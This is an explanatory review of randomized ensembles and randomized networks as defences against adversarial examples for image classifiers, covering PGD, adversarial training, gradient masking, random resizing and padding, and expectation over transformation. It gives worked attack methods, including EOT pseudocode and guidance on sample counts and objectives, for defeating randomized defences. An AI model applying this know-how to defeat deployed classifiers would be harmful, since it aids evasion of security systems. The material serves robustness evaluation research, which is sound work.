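# Randomized ensembles of classifiers as a defence against adversarial examples, and their evaluation with expectation over transformation

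## Randomized ensembles, adversarial attacks and how robustness is measured

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes a picture and returns a label such as "dog" or "truck". A randomized ensemble consists of several member classifiers. For each picture, it picks one member at random and returns that member's label. A related method uses a single network and randomly perturbs its input, internal values or weights. Researchers have proposed both as defences against adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has slightly altered to make a classifier err. An attacker who cannot know which classifier will be used should find it harder to prepare an input that fools it.

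This idea is hard to test. An attack on a randomized classifier may fail because the classifier is robust or only because the randomness disrupted the attack, and the two cases can look the same in a table of results.

### Small changes that fool a network

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to the pixels of a correctly classified image that would make a network give it a wrong label of their choice. They found such changes for every sample on every network they studied, and the changes were hardly visible. Random noise reduces accuracy far less. On handwritten digits, noise heavy enough to make the digits hard to read still left 51% of them correctly classified, while much smaller adversarial changes left none.

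Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that tiny changes to an input can matter so much because their effects add up. Suppose a classifier computes a score as a weighted sum of $n$ pixel values, and the attacker may shift each value by at most $\epsilon$. If the attacker shifts every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so shifts of 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 can raise the score by about $92m$.

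Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not weighted sums, behave linearly enough for the same trick to work. The loss is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability, and its gradient measures how fast the loss rises as each pixel value rises. In the fast gradient sign method, the attacker computes this gradient and shifts every pixel value by $\epsilon$ in the direction of the gradient's sign. The standard illustration is an image of a panda that the network confidently labels "gibbon" after the shift, which OpenAI later reused in an introduction to adversarial examples.

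An attacker who could change an image without limit would always fool the classifier, so every test fixes a perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budget is 8/255 in the maximum norm. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change each of the image's 3,072 values by at most eight. Some papers round this budget to 0.031. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size in a hundred classes, and ImageNet has larger photographs in a thousand.

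Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted budgets of 8/255 for both CIFAR sets and 4/255 for ImageNet in *RobustBench*, a public ranking of defences. They also set a separate budget of 0.5 in the Euclidean norm for the CIFAR sets. Tests under the RobustBench guidelines use all 10,000 CIFAR test images but a fixed 5,000 from ImageNet. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) followed these guidelines.

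These budgets are conventions, and they have critics. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argued that changes of 8/255 are unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors catch the altered images almost perfectly, and that results on small images carry over poorly to large ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) granted that real attackers do not keep to such norm bounds, but defended the practice because a classifier that fails under this narrow, well-defined threat will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

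### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

The workhorse attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats the fast gradient sign step in small pieces. Write $x$ for the picture, $y$ for its correct label, $\delta$ for the perturbation and $a$ for the step size. In the maximum norm each round computes

$$\delta \leftarrow \mathrm{clip}\big(\delta + a\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x+\delta,\,y)),\,-\epsilon,\,\epsilon\big).$$

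The attack starts from a random $\delta$ within the budget. It runs the perturbed picture through the network, computes the gradient of the loss $L$, moves every pixel value by $a$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clips any value that falls outside the budget. For example, a pixel value of 100 with a budget of 8 can range from 92 to 108. If the random start puts it at 105 and the gradient stays positive, steps of size 2 move it to 107 and then to 109, which is clipped to 108.

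Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued for using PGD as a general test of robustness. They ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of five examples, and the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find much better perturbations. Their evidence came from ordinary networks, which return the same gradient each time for the same input.

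The same paper turned the attack into a defence. Adversarial training chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where $S$ is the set of perturbations within the budget. In practice the training program attacks each batch of pictures with PGD and then adjusts the weights so that the network classifies the attacked pictures correctly. On CIFAR-10, with seven PGD steps of size 2 and a budget of 8 (both out of 255), the resulting network classified 87.3% of clean test pictures correctly, against 95.2% for a network of that architecture with ordinary training. Under the one-step fast gradient sign method it kept 56.1%, and under PGD with 20 steps 45.8%. By March 2021 the leading CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench stood at 66.56%.

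Training on random noise is not a substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues compared the two on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, where their undefended network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial examples. Adversarial training reduced this error rate to 17.9%, but training with random noise of the same maximum size gave 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. A random vector is as likely to point with the weights as against them, so its average effect on a score is zero.

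Adversarial training is still the benchmark for other defences. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), it remains empirically robust but scales poorly with model size, reduces accuracy on clean inputs and does not carry over from one kind of perturbation to another.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker knows everything about the defence, including its weights. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) makes an exception for random defences, where the attacker knows the distribution of the randomness but not the individual draw. Carlini and colleagues defended this exception by analogy with cryptography, where the algorithm is public and only the key is secret. A legitimate secret must be easy to replace, and nobody should be able to extract it by querying the system. Randomness drawn afresh for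 each input meets both conditions. A single random vector that the defender adds to every output does not, because an attacker can recover it by subtracting the expected output from the observed one.

A query-based attacker sees only the classifier's outputs for the inputs they submit, either scores for all classes or just the winning label. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) notes that white-box testing is the most common kind because it permits the strongest attacks. Robustness against a white-box attacker implies robustness against a query-based one, but not the reverse. A randomized defence can therefore be weak in white-box tests and still be an obstacle to a query-based attacker, who has to work from noisy outputs.

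An adaptive attack uses knowledge of a particular defence and is designed specifically to break it. Testing a defence only against off-the-shelf attacks gives little evidence that it is robust. Even an evaluation that includes adaptive attacks can miss weaknesses. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose inventors had already tried adaptive attacks of their own. No single strategy would have worked against all thirteen.

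### The attacker moves first

A randomized ensemble has members $f_1,\dots,f_M$ and probabilities $\alpha_1,\dots,\alpha_M$ that sum to one. For an input $x$, it draws member $i$ with probability $\alpha_i$ and returns $f_i(x)$. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, stress that the draw must not depend on $x$, since an attacker could otherwise influence it by changing $x$.

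Besides choosing at random among separate models, a defence can randomly resize the input or add noise to it, switch off random features in a network's inner layers, draw the weights from a distribution, or randomly perturb the scores before returning them. *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (Pinot, Meunier and colleagues, 2021) covers all of these by defining a randomized classifier as one that maps each input to a probability distribution over labels and then samples a label from it. A network with random noise at its input fits the notation above if each possible noise vector counts as a member, but there are then too many members to list, so the sum becomes an average that a tester has to estimate from samples.

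Robust accuracy for a randomized ensemble is

$$A(\alpha)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\min_{\delta\in S}\;\sum_{i=1}^{M}\alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}\{f_i(x+\delta)=y\}\Big],$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. The sum is the probability that the member drawn gives the correct label. The attacker picks the one $\delta$ that makes this probability as small as possible, and the outer expectation averages over test pictures. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, write the same quantity as adversarial risk, which is $1-A(\alpha)$.

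The minimum is outside the sum because the attacker must choose a perturbation before the defender draws a member. If the attacker could see the draw first, the minimum would move inside the sum, each member would face a perturbation tailored to it, and the result would be the weighted average of the members' individual robust accuracies. A randomized ensemble's robust accuracy is therefore at least as high as that average, but it is not guaranteed to be higher than that of its best member.

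If a randomized ensemble has three members, each equally likely to be chosen and all correct on the clean picture, the outcome depends on how many of them the perturbation fools. The table compares this ensemble with a voting ensemble, which runs all three members and returns the majority label, for the case where all fooled members give the same wrong label.

| Members fooled | Expected accuracy when sampling | Majority vote |
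|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | correct |
| 1 | 2/3 | correct |
| 2 | 1/3 | wrong |
| 3 | 0 | wrong |

Suppose the budget allows the attacker to fool any one member, but never two with the same perturbation. Each member on its own then has robust accuracy zero on this picture, because an attacker who knows which one will answer simply targets it. Sampling raises the figure to 2/3, and voting raises it to 1. Now suppose some perturbation fools two at once. Sampling still gives the right answer a third of the time, while the vote is lost for certain. Neither method wins everywhere. (Many voting ensembles add up the members' scores instead of counting votes, and there one very confident member can outweigh the other two.)

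The robustness of a randomized ensemble therefore depends on how often one perturbation fools several members, and this happens a lot. Szegedy and colleagues found that examples made for one network often fool another with a different architecture or different training data. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Mądry and colleagues, seven-step PGD computed on an adversarially trained network reduced its accuracy to 50.0%. The same attack computed on an independently trained copy reduced it to 64.2%, so about three-fifths of the loss of accuracy carried over. By rough arithmetic, an ensemble that chose between two such copies with equal probability would keep about 57% accuracy against an attacker who targeted only one of them. An attacker who targeted both could push that lower.

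### Why randomize, and what can go wrong

Randomized ensembles are appealing because the attacker does not know which member will classify a picture. They also need less computation than voting ensembles. A voting ensemble runs all $M$ members for every picture, and Dbouk and Shanbhag put the extra computation of the leading robust ones at four to five times that of a single model. They add that a single larger network with adversarial training can match such an ensemble with the same amount of computation, which leaves little reason to use voting. A randomized ensemble runs only one member per picture, though the device still has to store them all.

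Despite these attractions, a randomized ensemble can appear more robust than it is, whatever the quality of its members. PGD needs gradients that lead it toward a damaging perturbation. Against a random classifier, each step uses the gradient of whichever member was drawn, and the next step may draw another member whose gradient points elsewhere. The steps partly cancel, the attack stalls, and the tester records high robust accuracy even though a damaging perturbation exists within the budget. This is a case of gradient masking, in which the attack fails although, as Carlini and colleagues put it, the space of adversarial perturbations has not shrunk. Attackers usually respond by averaging gradients over many draws, a method known as expectation over transformation (EOT).

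Gradient masking was common among early defences. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, only some of them randomized, and found that seven relied on masked gradients. Their new attacks broke six of the seven completely and one partly. Adversarial training, which did not rely on masked gradients, had 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

They also listed five warning signs: one-step attacks outperform iterative ones, query-based attacks outperform white-box ones, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger perturbation budget fails to raise the attack's success rate, and an unlimited budget fails to bring it to 100%. Any of these suggests a broken attack, since a stronger attacker should never do worse. But the absence of all five does not show that the attack works. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation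 Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, studied defences that inject noise into a network and warned that such a defence can show none of the signs and still owe its apparent robustness to masked gradients.

RobustBench admitted only classifiers whose computation is fully deterministic. Croce and colleagues argued that randomness makes gradient estimates noisy and standard attacks much less effective, and that averaging over draws does not always fix this. They accepted that randomization can improve robustness, but they knew of no standard test that would reliably measure by how much, so each randomized defence had to be tested with attacks designed specifically for it.

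## Random resizing and padding, and the attack that averages over the randomness

*Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) proposed a randomized defence that can be added to an existing network without retraining it. The defence applies two random steps to an image before an ImageNet classifier sees it. The first resizes the image from 299 by 299 pixels to a random size from 299 up to 330. The second pads the resized image with zeros, in random amounts on each side, until it measures 331 by 331.

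Each combination of size and position counts as one member of a randomized ensemble whose members all share the same weights. A picture of size $r$ can be placed in the larger square in $(332-r)^2$ positions, so the smallest size has 1,089 positions and the largest has 4. The 32 sizes give 12,528 combinations in total.

Xie and colleagues expected the defence to work because iterative attacks, which take many small steps, tend to overfit their perturbations to one network and one exact arrangement of pixels. A slight shift or rescaling then makes the perturbation less effective. One-step attacks are cruder but less affected by such changes, so Xie and colleagues also tested the random layers on an adversarially trained network, which already resisted one-step attacks.

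The random layers reduced accuracy only slightly on clean images. The test set was 5,000 ImageNet images that all four tested networks classified correctly without the layers. With the layers added, Inception-v3, a standard ImageNet network, still got 97.3% right, and an adversarially trained version of the larger Inception-ResNet-v2 got 99.2%.

### Three attack scenarios

Xie and colleagues considered three attackers. One did not know about the random layers and attacked the bare network. Another knew about them and attacked the network under a single fixed pattern, with the unresized picture in the centre and 16 zeros on every side. The best informed attacked 21 fixed patterns at once: sizes 299, 307, 315 and 323, each in the four corners and the centre, plus size 331, which fills the whole square. (The defence never draws size 331, so this attacker wasted one pattern.)

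All of them used the fast gradient sign method and two iterative attacks, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which look for the smallest change, measured by the Euclidean norm, that alters the label. The table gives the remaining accuracy when the defence drew its own random patterns. The figures for 21 patterns come from only 500 pictures because of the computation involved.

| Network and attack | Attacker unaware of the layers | One fixed pattern | 21 fixed patterns |
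|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3, one step, budget 10/255 | 52.4% | 51.8% | 32.8% |
| Inception-v3, DeepFool | 98.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Inception-v3, Carlini–Wagner | 96.9% | 97.4% | 62.9% |
| Adversarially trained, one step, budget 10/255 | 94.3% | 95.2% | 87.9% |
| Adversarially trained, DeepFool | 99.1% | 99.2% | 93.5% |
| Adversarially trained, Carlini–Wagner | 98.8% | 99.1% | 86.1% |

On Inception-v3 the one-step attack did far more damage than the two iterative attacks, which is one of the warning signs of gradient masking. But the comparison is confounded because the one-step attack used its full perturbation budget in the maximum norm, while the iterative attacks stop close to the point where the label changes, so even a mild disturbance can change it back.

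The Carlini–Wagner attack cut Inception-v3's accuracy to 0.6% on the 21 patterns the attacker used, but accuracy rose to 62.9% when the defence drew new patterns. For the one-step attack, accuracy was 30.4% on the attacker's patterns and 32.8% on new ones. Xie and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment in which the picture could sit in only four positions, one pixel apart. When they used the Carlini–Wagner attack against three of the positions, accuracy was 0.8% on those three and 70.2% on the fourth.

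Xie and colleagues read these gaps as evidence for the defence, but the gaps would also appear if the attacker had optimized against the wrong target. They considered a stronger attacker who would take all 12,528 patterns into account, but dismissed this as "computationally impossible" and doubted that such an attack would converge.

### Second place in the 2017 competition

The defence also did well against other people's attacks. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest at the 2017 NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) in which independent teams submitted attacks and defences as programs. The organizers ran the attacks on 5,000 new pictures, with budgets between 4/255 and 16/255, and tested every defence on the results. Xie and colleagues entered a slightly modified version of the adversarially trained network with random layers.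 It used sizes from 310 up, flipped the picture half of the time, and averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns. It scored 0.924 against 156 attacks and came second of 107 defences. The same network without the random layers scored 0.773 and came 56th.

That is a large improvement, but the score is an average over all attacks, including weak ones. Against the single attack that hurt it most, the entry kept an accuracy of 25.2%, compared with 1.9% for the network without random layers. The winning defence kept 11.8% in its worst case. The attackers also worked blind. They could neither inspect nor query the defences, and had to hope that examples made on their own networks would carry over. The ranking is therefore good evidence that random resizing disrupts transferred examples, and it says almost nothing about a white-box attacker. (Averaging over 30 patterns also brings the entry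 closer to a voting ensemble than to a classifier that draws one member.)

Sangxia Huang, who came second in both of the competition's attack tracks, was already averaging over random transformations. Huang computed gradients under several random distortions of the picture and stepped along their average, so that the resulting examples would fool unfamiliar networks. Huang did this only for attacks that aimed at any wrong label. The distortions severely lowered the success rate of attacks aimed at one chosen label, even against networks whose gradients Huang could compute.

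### Expectation over transformation

A general method for this kind of averaging had been public since July 2017. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, developed it to make adversarial objects in the physical world. A picture that fools a network on a computer often stops working once someone prints it and photographs it, because the angle, the lighting and the camera's noise all change what the network receives. They therefore optimized the picture's average effect over a whole distribution $T$ of transformations $t$. With $x$ for the original picture, $x'$ for the altered one and $y_t$ for the wrong label they wanted, they maximized

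$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y_t\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big].$$

In the original form of EOT, the first term rewards pictures that produce the wrong label under many transformations. The second penalizes visible differences $d$ from the unmodified picture, with weight $\lambda$.

The attack worked on both digital images and physical objects. Across 1,000 ImageNet images, an average of 96.4% of random transformations (rotation, rescaling, shifting, noise and changes of brightness) produced the chosen wrong label. For simulated three-dimensional objects, the figure was 83.4%. A 3D-printed turtle with an adversarial pattern was photographed 100 times from many viewpoints. The network labelled it "rifle" in 82 photographs and "turtle" in two. It labelled a 3D-printed baseball "espresso" in 59 photographs and "baseball" in ten.

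To attack a randomized classifier, one replaces the camera with the defender's random draw. Write $r$ for the draw, $R$ for its distribution and $f_r$ for the classifier that results. For random resizing, $r$ is a size and a position. The attacker now looks for

$$\max_{\delta\in S}\;J(\delta),\qquad J(\delta)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim R}\big[L(f_r(x+\delta),y)\big],$$

with a fixed perturbation budget in place of the penalty term. PGD needs the gradient of $J$. If there are finitely many patterns and pattern $r$ has probability $p_r$, then $J$ is a weighted sum of losses, and the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients:

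$$\nabla_\delta J(\delta)=\nabla_\delta\sum_r p_r\,L(f_r(x+\delta),y)=\sum_r p_r\,\nabla_\delta L(f_r(x+\delta),y)=\mathbb{E}_{r\sim R}\big[\nabla_\delta L(f_r(x+\delta),y)\big].$$

The middle step requires that the probabilities $p_r$ do not depend on $\delta$. This holds here because the defence picks the size and position regardless of the picture's content. For continuous randomness such as added noise, an integral replaces the sum, and the exchange is valid under mild smoothness conditions.

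The right-hand side is an average, and a sample can estimate an average. The attacker makes $K$ independent draws $r_1,\dots,r_K$ and computes

$$\hat g_K=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}\nabla_\delta L(f_{r_k}(x+\delta),y).$$

This estimate is correct on average for every $K$, and its typical error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt K$. For a given $K$, the error depends on how much the gradients differ from one pattern to the next, not on the total number of patterns. The exact gradient for random resizing takes 12,528 passes through the network at every step, while an estimate with $K=30$ takes 30, and would still take 30 if the defence had a billion patterns. The claim of impossibility was wrong because the attacker never has to go through all the patterns.

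Inside PGD, with $N$ steps of size $a$, the procedure is:

```
delta = random point within the budget
repeat N times:
    g = 0
    repeat K times:
        r = new random draw from R
        g = g + gradient of L(f_r(x + delta), y) with respect to delta
    delta = clip(delta + a * sign(g / K), -epsilon, epsilon)
return delta
```

With $K=1$ this is ordinary PGD against a randomized classifier. After the loop finishes, the tester has to classify $x+\delta$ under new random draws and record how often the label is correct. Reusing the draws from the attack would repeat the mistake of measuring success on the attacker's own 21 patterns.

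EOT does not guarantee that an attack will succeed. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues noted that a wider distribution of transformations generally requires a larger perturbation. A defence could therefore be random enough that no perturbation within the budget works on most draws. Such a defence would be truly robust, and EOT is a way to test for this.

### Why fresh draws succeed where fixed patterns overfit

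The 21-pattern attack and EOT both average over several patterns, and 21 is not a small number for EOT. The difference is that EOT draws new patterns at each step, while the 21-pattern attack reuses the same ones.

A picture of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, which gives an attacker enough freedom to find a perturbation that fools the network under 21 particular arrangements but may not fool it under the other 12,507 or so. Similarly, a model with a great many parameters can fit 21 training examples perfectly and still do badly on new ones.

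One can think of each pattern's gradient as the sum of a part shared with most other patterns and a part specific to that pattern. If the attacker uses the same 21 patterns at every step, the specific parts point in much the same direction each time and accumulate along with the shared part. Drawing new patterns at every step keeps changing the specific parts, so they mostly cancel over the run while the shared part keeps adding up. The perturbation then consists mostly of changes that fool the network at nearly every size and position.

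The attack doesn't have to draw an entirely new set of resizing and padding patterns at each step. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues attacked three-dimensional objects by averaging over batches of 40 views, and they reused up to 80% of each batch because rendering took a lot of computation. Replacing the rest was enough for the resulting adversarial patterns to work on views that the attack had never used.

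### From 32.8% to zero

Athalye and colleagues included random resizing in their 2018 study of nine defences. They attributed the lowest accuracy that Xie and colleagues had reported for Inception-v3, 32.8%, to an attack that had overfitted to its fixed patterns. When they applied EOT with a budget of about 8/255, accuracy fell to 0.0%.

The evaluation also made the attack's task harder than it had to be. The attack aimed for a randomly chosen wrong label for each picture, and it reached that label on 100% of pictures. A picture counted as broken only if the classifier got it wrong on all ten random draws. This rule tends to overstate the expected accuracy, because a single correct draw is enough for a picture to count as correctly classified, but the measured accuracy was still zero. The ImageNet tests used 1,000 pictures, so the classifier gave no correct label in about 10,000 draws.

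The two figures do not come from a controlled comparison. The 32.8% comes from a one-step attack on 500 pictures with a slightly larger budget of 10/255, whereas Athalye and colleagues used at least 100 steps in their iterative attacks. Some of the drop must come from the extra steps, and no experiment in either paper isolates the contribution of fresh draws. This matters little for judging the defence, because Athalye and colleagues found perturbations within a smaller budget that beat the classifier on essentially every draw. The robustness in the earlier table was therefore an artefact of the attacks used.

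The zero applies to Inception-v3 with ordinary training, which also had almost no robustness without the random layers. The competition entry used an adversarially trained network. *RAIN* (2020) later tested random padding and resizing on top of adversarial training under EOT attacks, and reported that accuracy dropped severely, to about 10 points below that of the paper's own method. The comparison comes from researchers promoting a rival method, but it gives no sign that random resizing adds anything to adversarial training.

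A parallel result comes from semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a picture instead of the whole picture. Arnab, Miksik and Torr (2017), in *On the Robustness of Semantic Segmentation Models to Adversarial Attacks*, studied the network Deeplab v2. They measured how much its labelled regions overlapped the true ones, and expressed the overlap under attack as a share of the overlap on clean pictures.

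Their first finding explains why random resizing looks good. With a budget of 8/255, an iterative attack computed at full resolution cut the full-resolution network's score to 15.5% of its clean value, while an attack computed at half resolution did it no damage. A single attack computed at half, three-quarter and full resolution together cut the score to between 16.8% and 20.4% of its clean value at each of the three resolutions. They concluded that attacks computed at several scales could defeat the defence of Xie and colleagues.

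They then tested four random transformations of the input: JPEG compression at random quality, random blur, random colour jitter and conversion to grey with random weights. All four raised robustness substantially against an attack that ignored them. When Arnab and colleagues averaged the gradient over ten random draws per step, JPEG compression and blur helped only marginally, and the other two not at all. (JPEG compression has no usable gradient, so they treated it as the identity when computing gradients.)

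The attacker needs to average over the same distribution of random transformations that the defence uses. A perturbation made for random JPEG compression or blur transferred poorly when the network's input went through colour jitter or greyscale conversion instead. A white-box attacker knows the distribution, so this requirement does not make the defence secure, but a tester who models the randomness wrongly will overestimate its robustness.

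### How many draws the attack needs

Papers that report an EOT attack nearly always state $K$, the number of samples averaged, which can determine whether the attack succeeds. PGD in the maximum norm uses only the sign of each coordinate of the gradient, so the attack depends on how often the sampled average has the right sign.

Suppose the true average gradient for one pixel value is 0.2 times the standard deviation of that gradient across draws. If the gradient is normally distributed across draws, the average of $K$ draws has the right sign with probability $\Phi(0.2\sqrt K)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

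| Draws per step, K | Probability of the right sign |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 0.86 |
| 100 | 0.98 |

With one draw, 42% of such pixel values move the wrong way at each step. Thirty draws reduce this to 14%, and a hundred to about 2%. The number of gradients grows in proportion to the number of draws, $K$. An attack of 100 steps needs 100 gradients per picture at $K=1$, 3,000 at $K=30$ and 10,000 at $K=100$. A test on 1,000 pictures at $K=100$ therefore needs ten million gradients. The required number of draws also grows with the inverse square of the ratio between the true gradient and the standard deviation. If that ratio were only 0.02, getting the sign right 98% of the time would take 10,000 draws per step.

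Published attacks mostly use far fewer draws. *Stochastic Security* (2020) gives 10 to 30 as the usual number. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 40 when they attacked a defence that randomly masks pixels, and *Learn2Perturb* (2020) used 80 at every PGD step. Athalye and colleagues found that 10 were enough against stochastic activation pruning, a defence that randomly switches off values inside the network.

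Whether such numbers are enough depends on the defence, and an evaluator can check by raising $K$ and seeing whether accuracy keeps falling. *DRIFT* (2025) reports such a test with 5, 10 and 20 draws per step. At a budget of 1/255, going from 5 to 20 draws lowered robust accuracy by 5.82 points, but only 1.06 of those came from going from 10 to 20, so the attack was close to its limit. At 8/255, the total drop was about 19 points, and going from 10 to 20 still accounted for 6.34. Accuracy could fall further with 40 or 100 draws, by an amount these figures don't show, so the value at $K=20$ is only an upper bound on robust accuracy.

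Extra draws sometimes don't strengthen the attack. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (2023) proposed a defence with random features and found EOT no stronger against it than standard PGD. A likely reason is that PGD also does some averaging, over its steps. If PGD takes thirty steps in the example above, with one new draw each, and the true gradient stays the same, a pixel value ends up on the right side of its starting point with probability 0.76, exactly where it started with probability 0.10, and on the wrong side with probability 0.14. One step with thirty draws gets the sign right with probability 0.86, which isn't much better for the same amount of computation. If the randomness is mild and the attack runs for hundreds of small steps, plain PGD may be enough. The calculation doesn't apply when the gradient changes quickly as the perturbation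 moves, because the draws from early steps are then out of date.

The final measurement also needs repeated random draws. The defence in *Stochastic Security* averages its output over many random runs before it gives a label, and for many pictures the label changed when there were few runs. About 150 runs made the label stable enough for testing. With fewer, a tester may mistake an unlucky sample for a successful attack.

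### Losses, probabilities or logits

A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities, from which the attacker computes the loss. An attack called EOT may average the logits, the probabilities or the losses over the defence's randomness, and the resulting attacks differ.

Suppose a defence has two equally likely patterns and two classes. Perturbation A gives the correct label a probability of 0.0001 under the first pattern and 0.9 under the second. Perturbation B gives it 0.4 under both. The attacker should prefer B, because it fools the classifier every time, while A fools it only half the time.

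| | Perturbation A | Perturbation B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected accuracy | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average of the losses | 4.66 | 0.92 |
| Loss of the average logits | 3.54 | 0.92 |
| Loss of the average probability | 0.80 | 0.92 |

An attack that maximizes the average loss picks A, because one extremely confident mistake on a single pattern raises the average more than two modest mistakes. Averaging the logits has the same weakness here, since one extreme score outweighs the other, but averaging the probabilities ranks B first.

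The gradients show where the difference comes from. Write $p_k$ for the probability of the correct label under draw $k$ and $\ell_k=-\log p_k$ for the loss. Then

$$\nabla\Big[-\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k}p_k\Big)\Big]=\sum_{k}\frac{p_k}{\sum_j p_j}\,\nabla \ell_k .$$

Averaging the losses gives every draw the weight $1/K$. Averaging the probabilities instead weights each draw by the probability of the correct label, so the attack concentrates on the draws where it has not yet succeeded. At perturbation A, over 99.9% of the weight falls on the second pattern, which is still classified correctly.

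In a targeted attack, which aims at one chosen wrong label, the weights in the same formula hinder the attacker. There $p_k$ is the probability of the target label, which the attacker wants to raise, so the draws where that label is already likely get the largest weights and the hard draws get almost none. This fits a result from the 2017 competition. Kurakin and colleagues include an account by the team FatFingers, which attacked several networks at once and found that averaging the losses worked better than averaging the probabilities for targeted attacks. The team explained this differently, saying that averaging the probabilities entangles the networks' outputs inside the logarithm, which makes the function hard to optimize. They also pointed out that, by Jensen's inequality, the average loss is never smaller than the loss of the average probability. Lowering the average loss therefore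 lowers an upper bound on the loss of the average probability. An upper bound doesn't help an untargeted attacker, who wants to raise the loss. The team that won both attack tracks averaged the logits.

The sampling error also depends on what the attacker averages. When the attacker averages losses, the $K$-draw gradient estimate is correct on average, because the gradient of an expectation equals the expectation of the gradient. When the attacker averages probabilities, the average is inside a logarithm, so the estimate is slightly biased for small $K$ and improves as $K$ grows. With a single draw per step, all three versions are identical, and the attack in effect performs gradient ascent on the average loss, whichever quantity the attacker meant to average.

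Authors use the name EOT for attacks that average different quantities. The turtle was made by averaging log-probabilities, which amounts to averaging losses, and *Improving the Behaviour of Vision Transformers with Token-consistent Stochastic Layers* (2021) likewise averages the gradients of the loss. Athalye and colleagues described EOT in 2018 as optimizing the classifier's expected output, and *Stochastic Security* averages logits before computing the loss. If a paper reports only "EOT with 30 draws", readers therefore can't tell which of these attacks it used.

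The attacker's objective should depend on how the defence produces its answer. If the defence averages the outputs of many draws, as the competition entry of Xie and colleagues did, the attacker should target that average. If it answers with a single draw, the relevant quantity is the expected accuracy, which has no useful gradient because each draw is either right or wrong. All three averages are then substitutes for the expected accuracy, and against some ensembles even the exact average loss steers the attack in the wrong direction.

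## Random activations and weights inside one network

Besides randomly resizing the input picture, a defender can randomize the network's weights or its activations, the values that one layer passes to the next. Each random draw $r$ again gives a slightly different classifier, so one stored network acts as an ensemble with one member for each possible draw. A layer that may drop any of its 1,000 activations gives up to $2^{1000}$ members, and Gaussian noise, which can take any value, gives infinitely many.

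Randomizing a single network is attractive because it takes less memory than storing many separate networks. In *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017) calculated that 100 separate copies of AlexNet, an early ImageNet network, would need 24 gigabytes, while a single copy needs 240 megabytes. The saving in computation is less clear, because the three defences in the table all average the outputs of several runs before they give a label, much as voting ensembles do.

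| Defence | What is random | Training | Runs averaged per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic activation pruning | Which activations each layer keeps | Ordinary, without the randomness | Several |
| Random self-ensemble | Noise added before every convolution layer | Ordinary pictures, with fresh noise each time | 50 in the main tests |
| Adv-BNN | Every weight | Adversarial examples, with fresh weights each time | 10 to 20 |

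### Dropping activations at random

Dhillon, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2018), in *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense*, treated defence as a game in which the best strategy is generally a random one. Their method makes $s$ draws with replacement from the activations $h_1,\dots,h_n$ of a layer, and picks $h_j$ with probability $p_j=|h_j|/\sum_k|h_k|$. It sets to zero every activation that it never picked and scales up the others:

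$$h_j\;\rightarrow\;\frac{h_j}{1-(1-p_j)^s}.$$

The denominator is the probability of picking $h_j$ at least once, so the average value of each activation stays the same. For example, with activations of 6, 3 and 1 and four draws, the layer keeps them with probabilities of 97%, 76% and 34%. Any it keeps are scaled up to about 6.2, 3.9 and 2.9 respectively.

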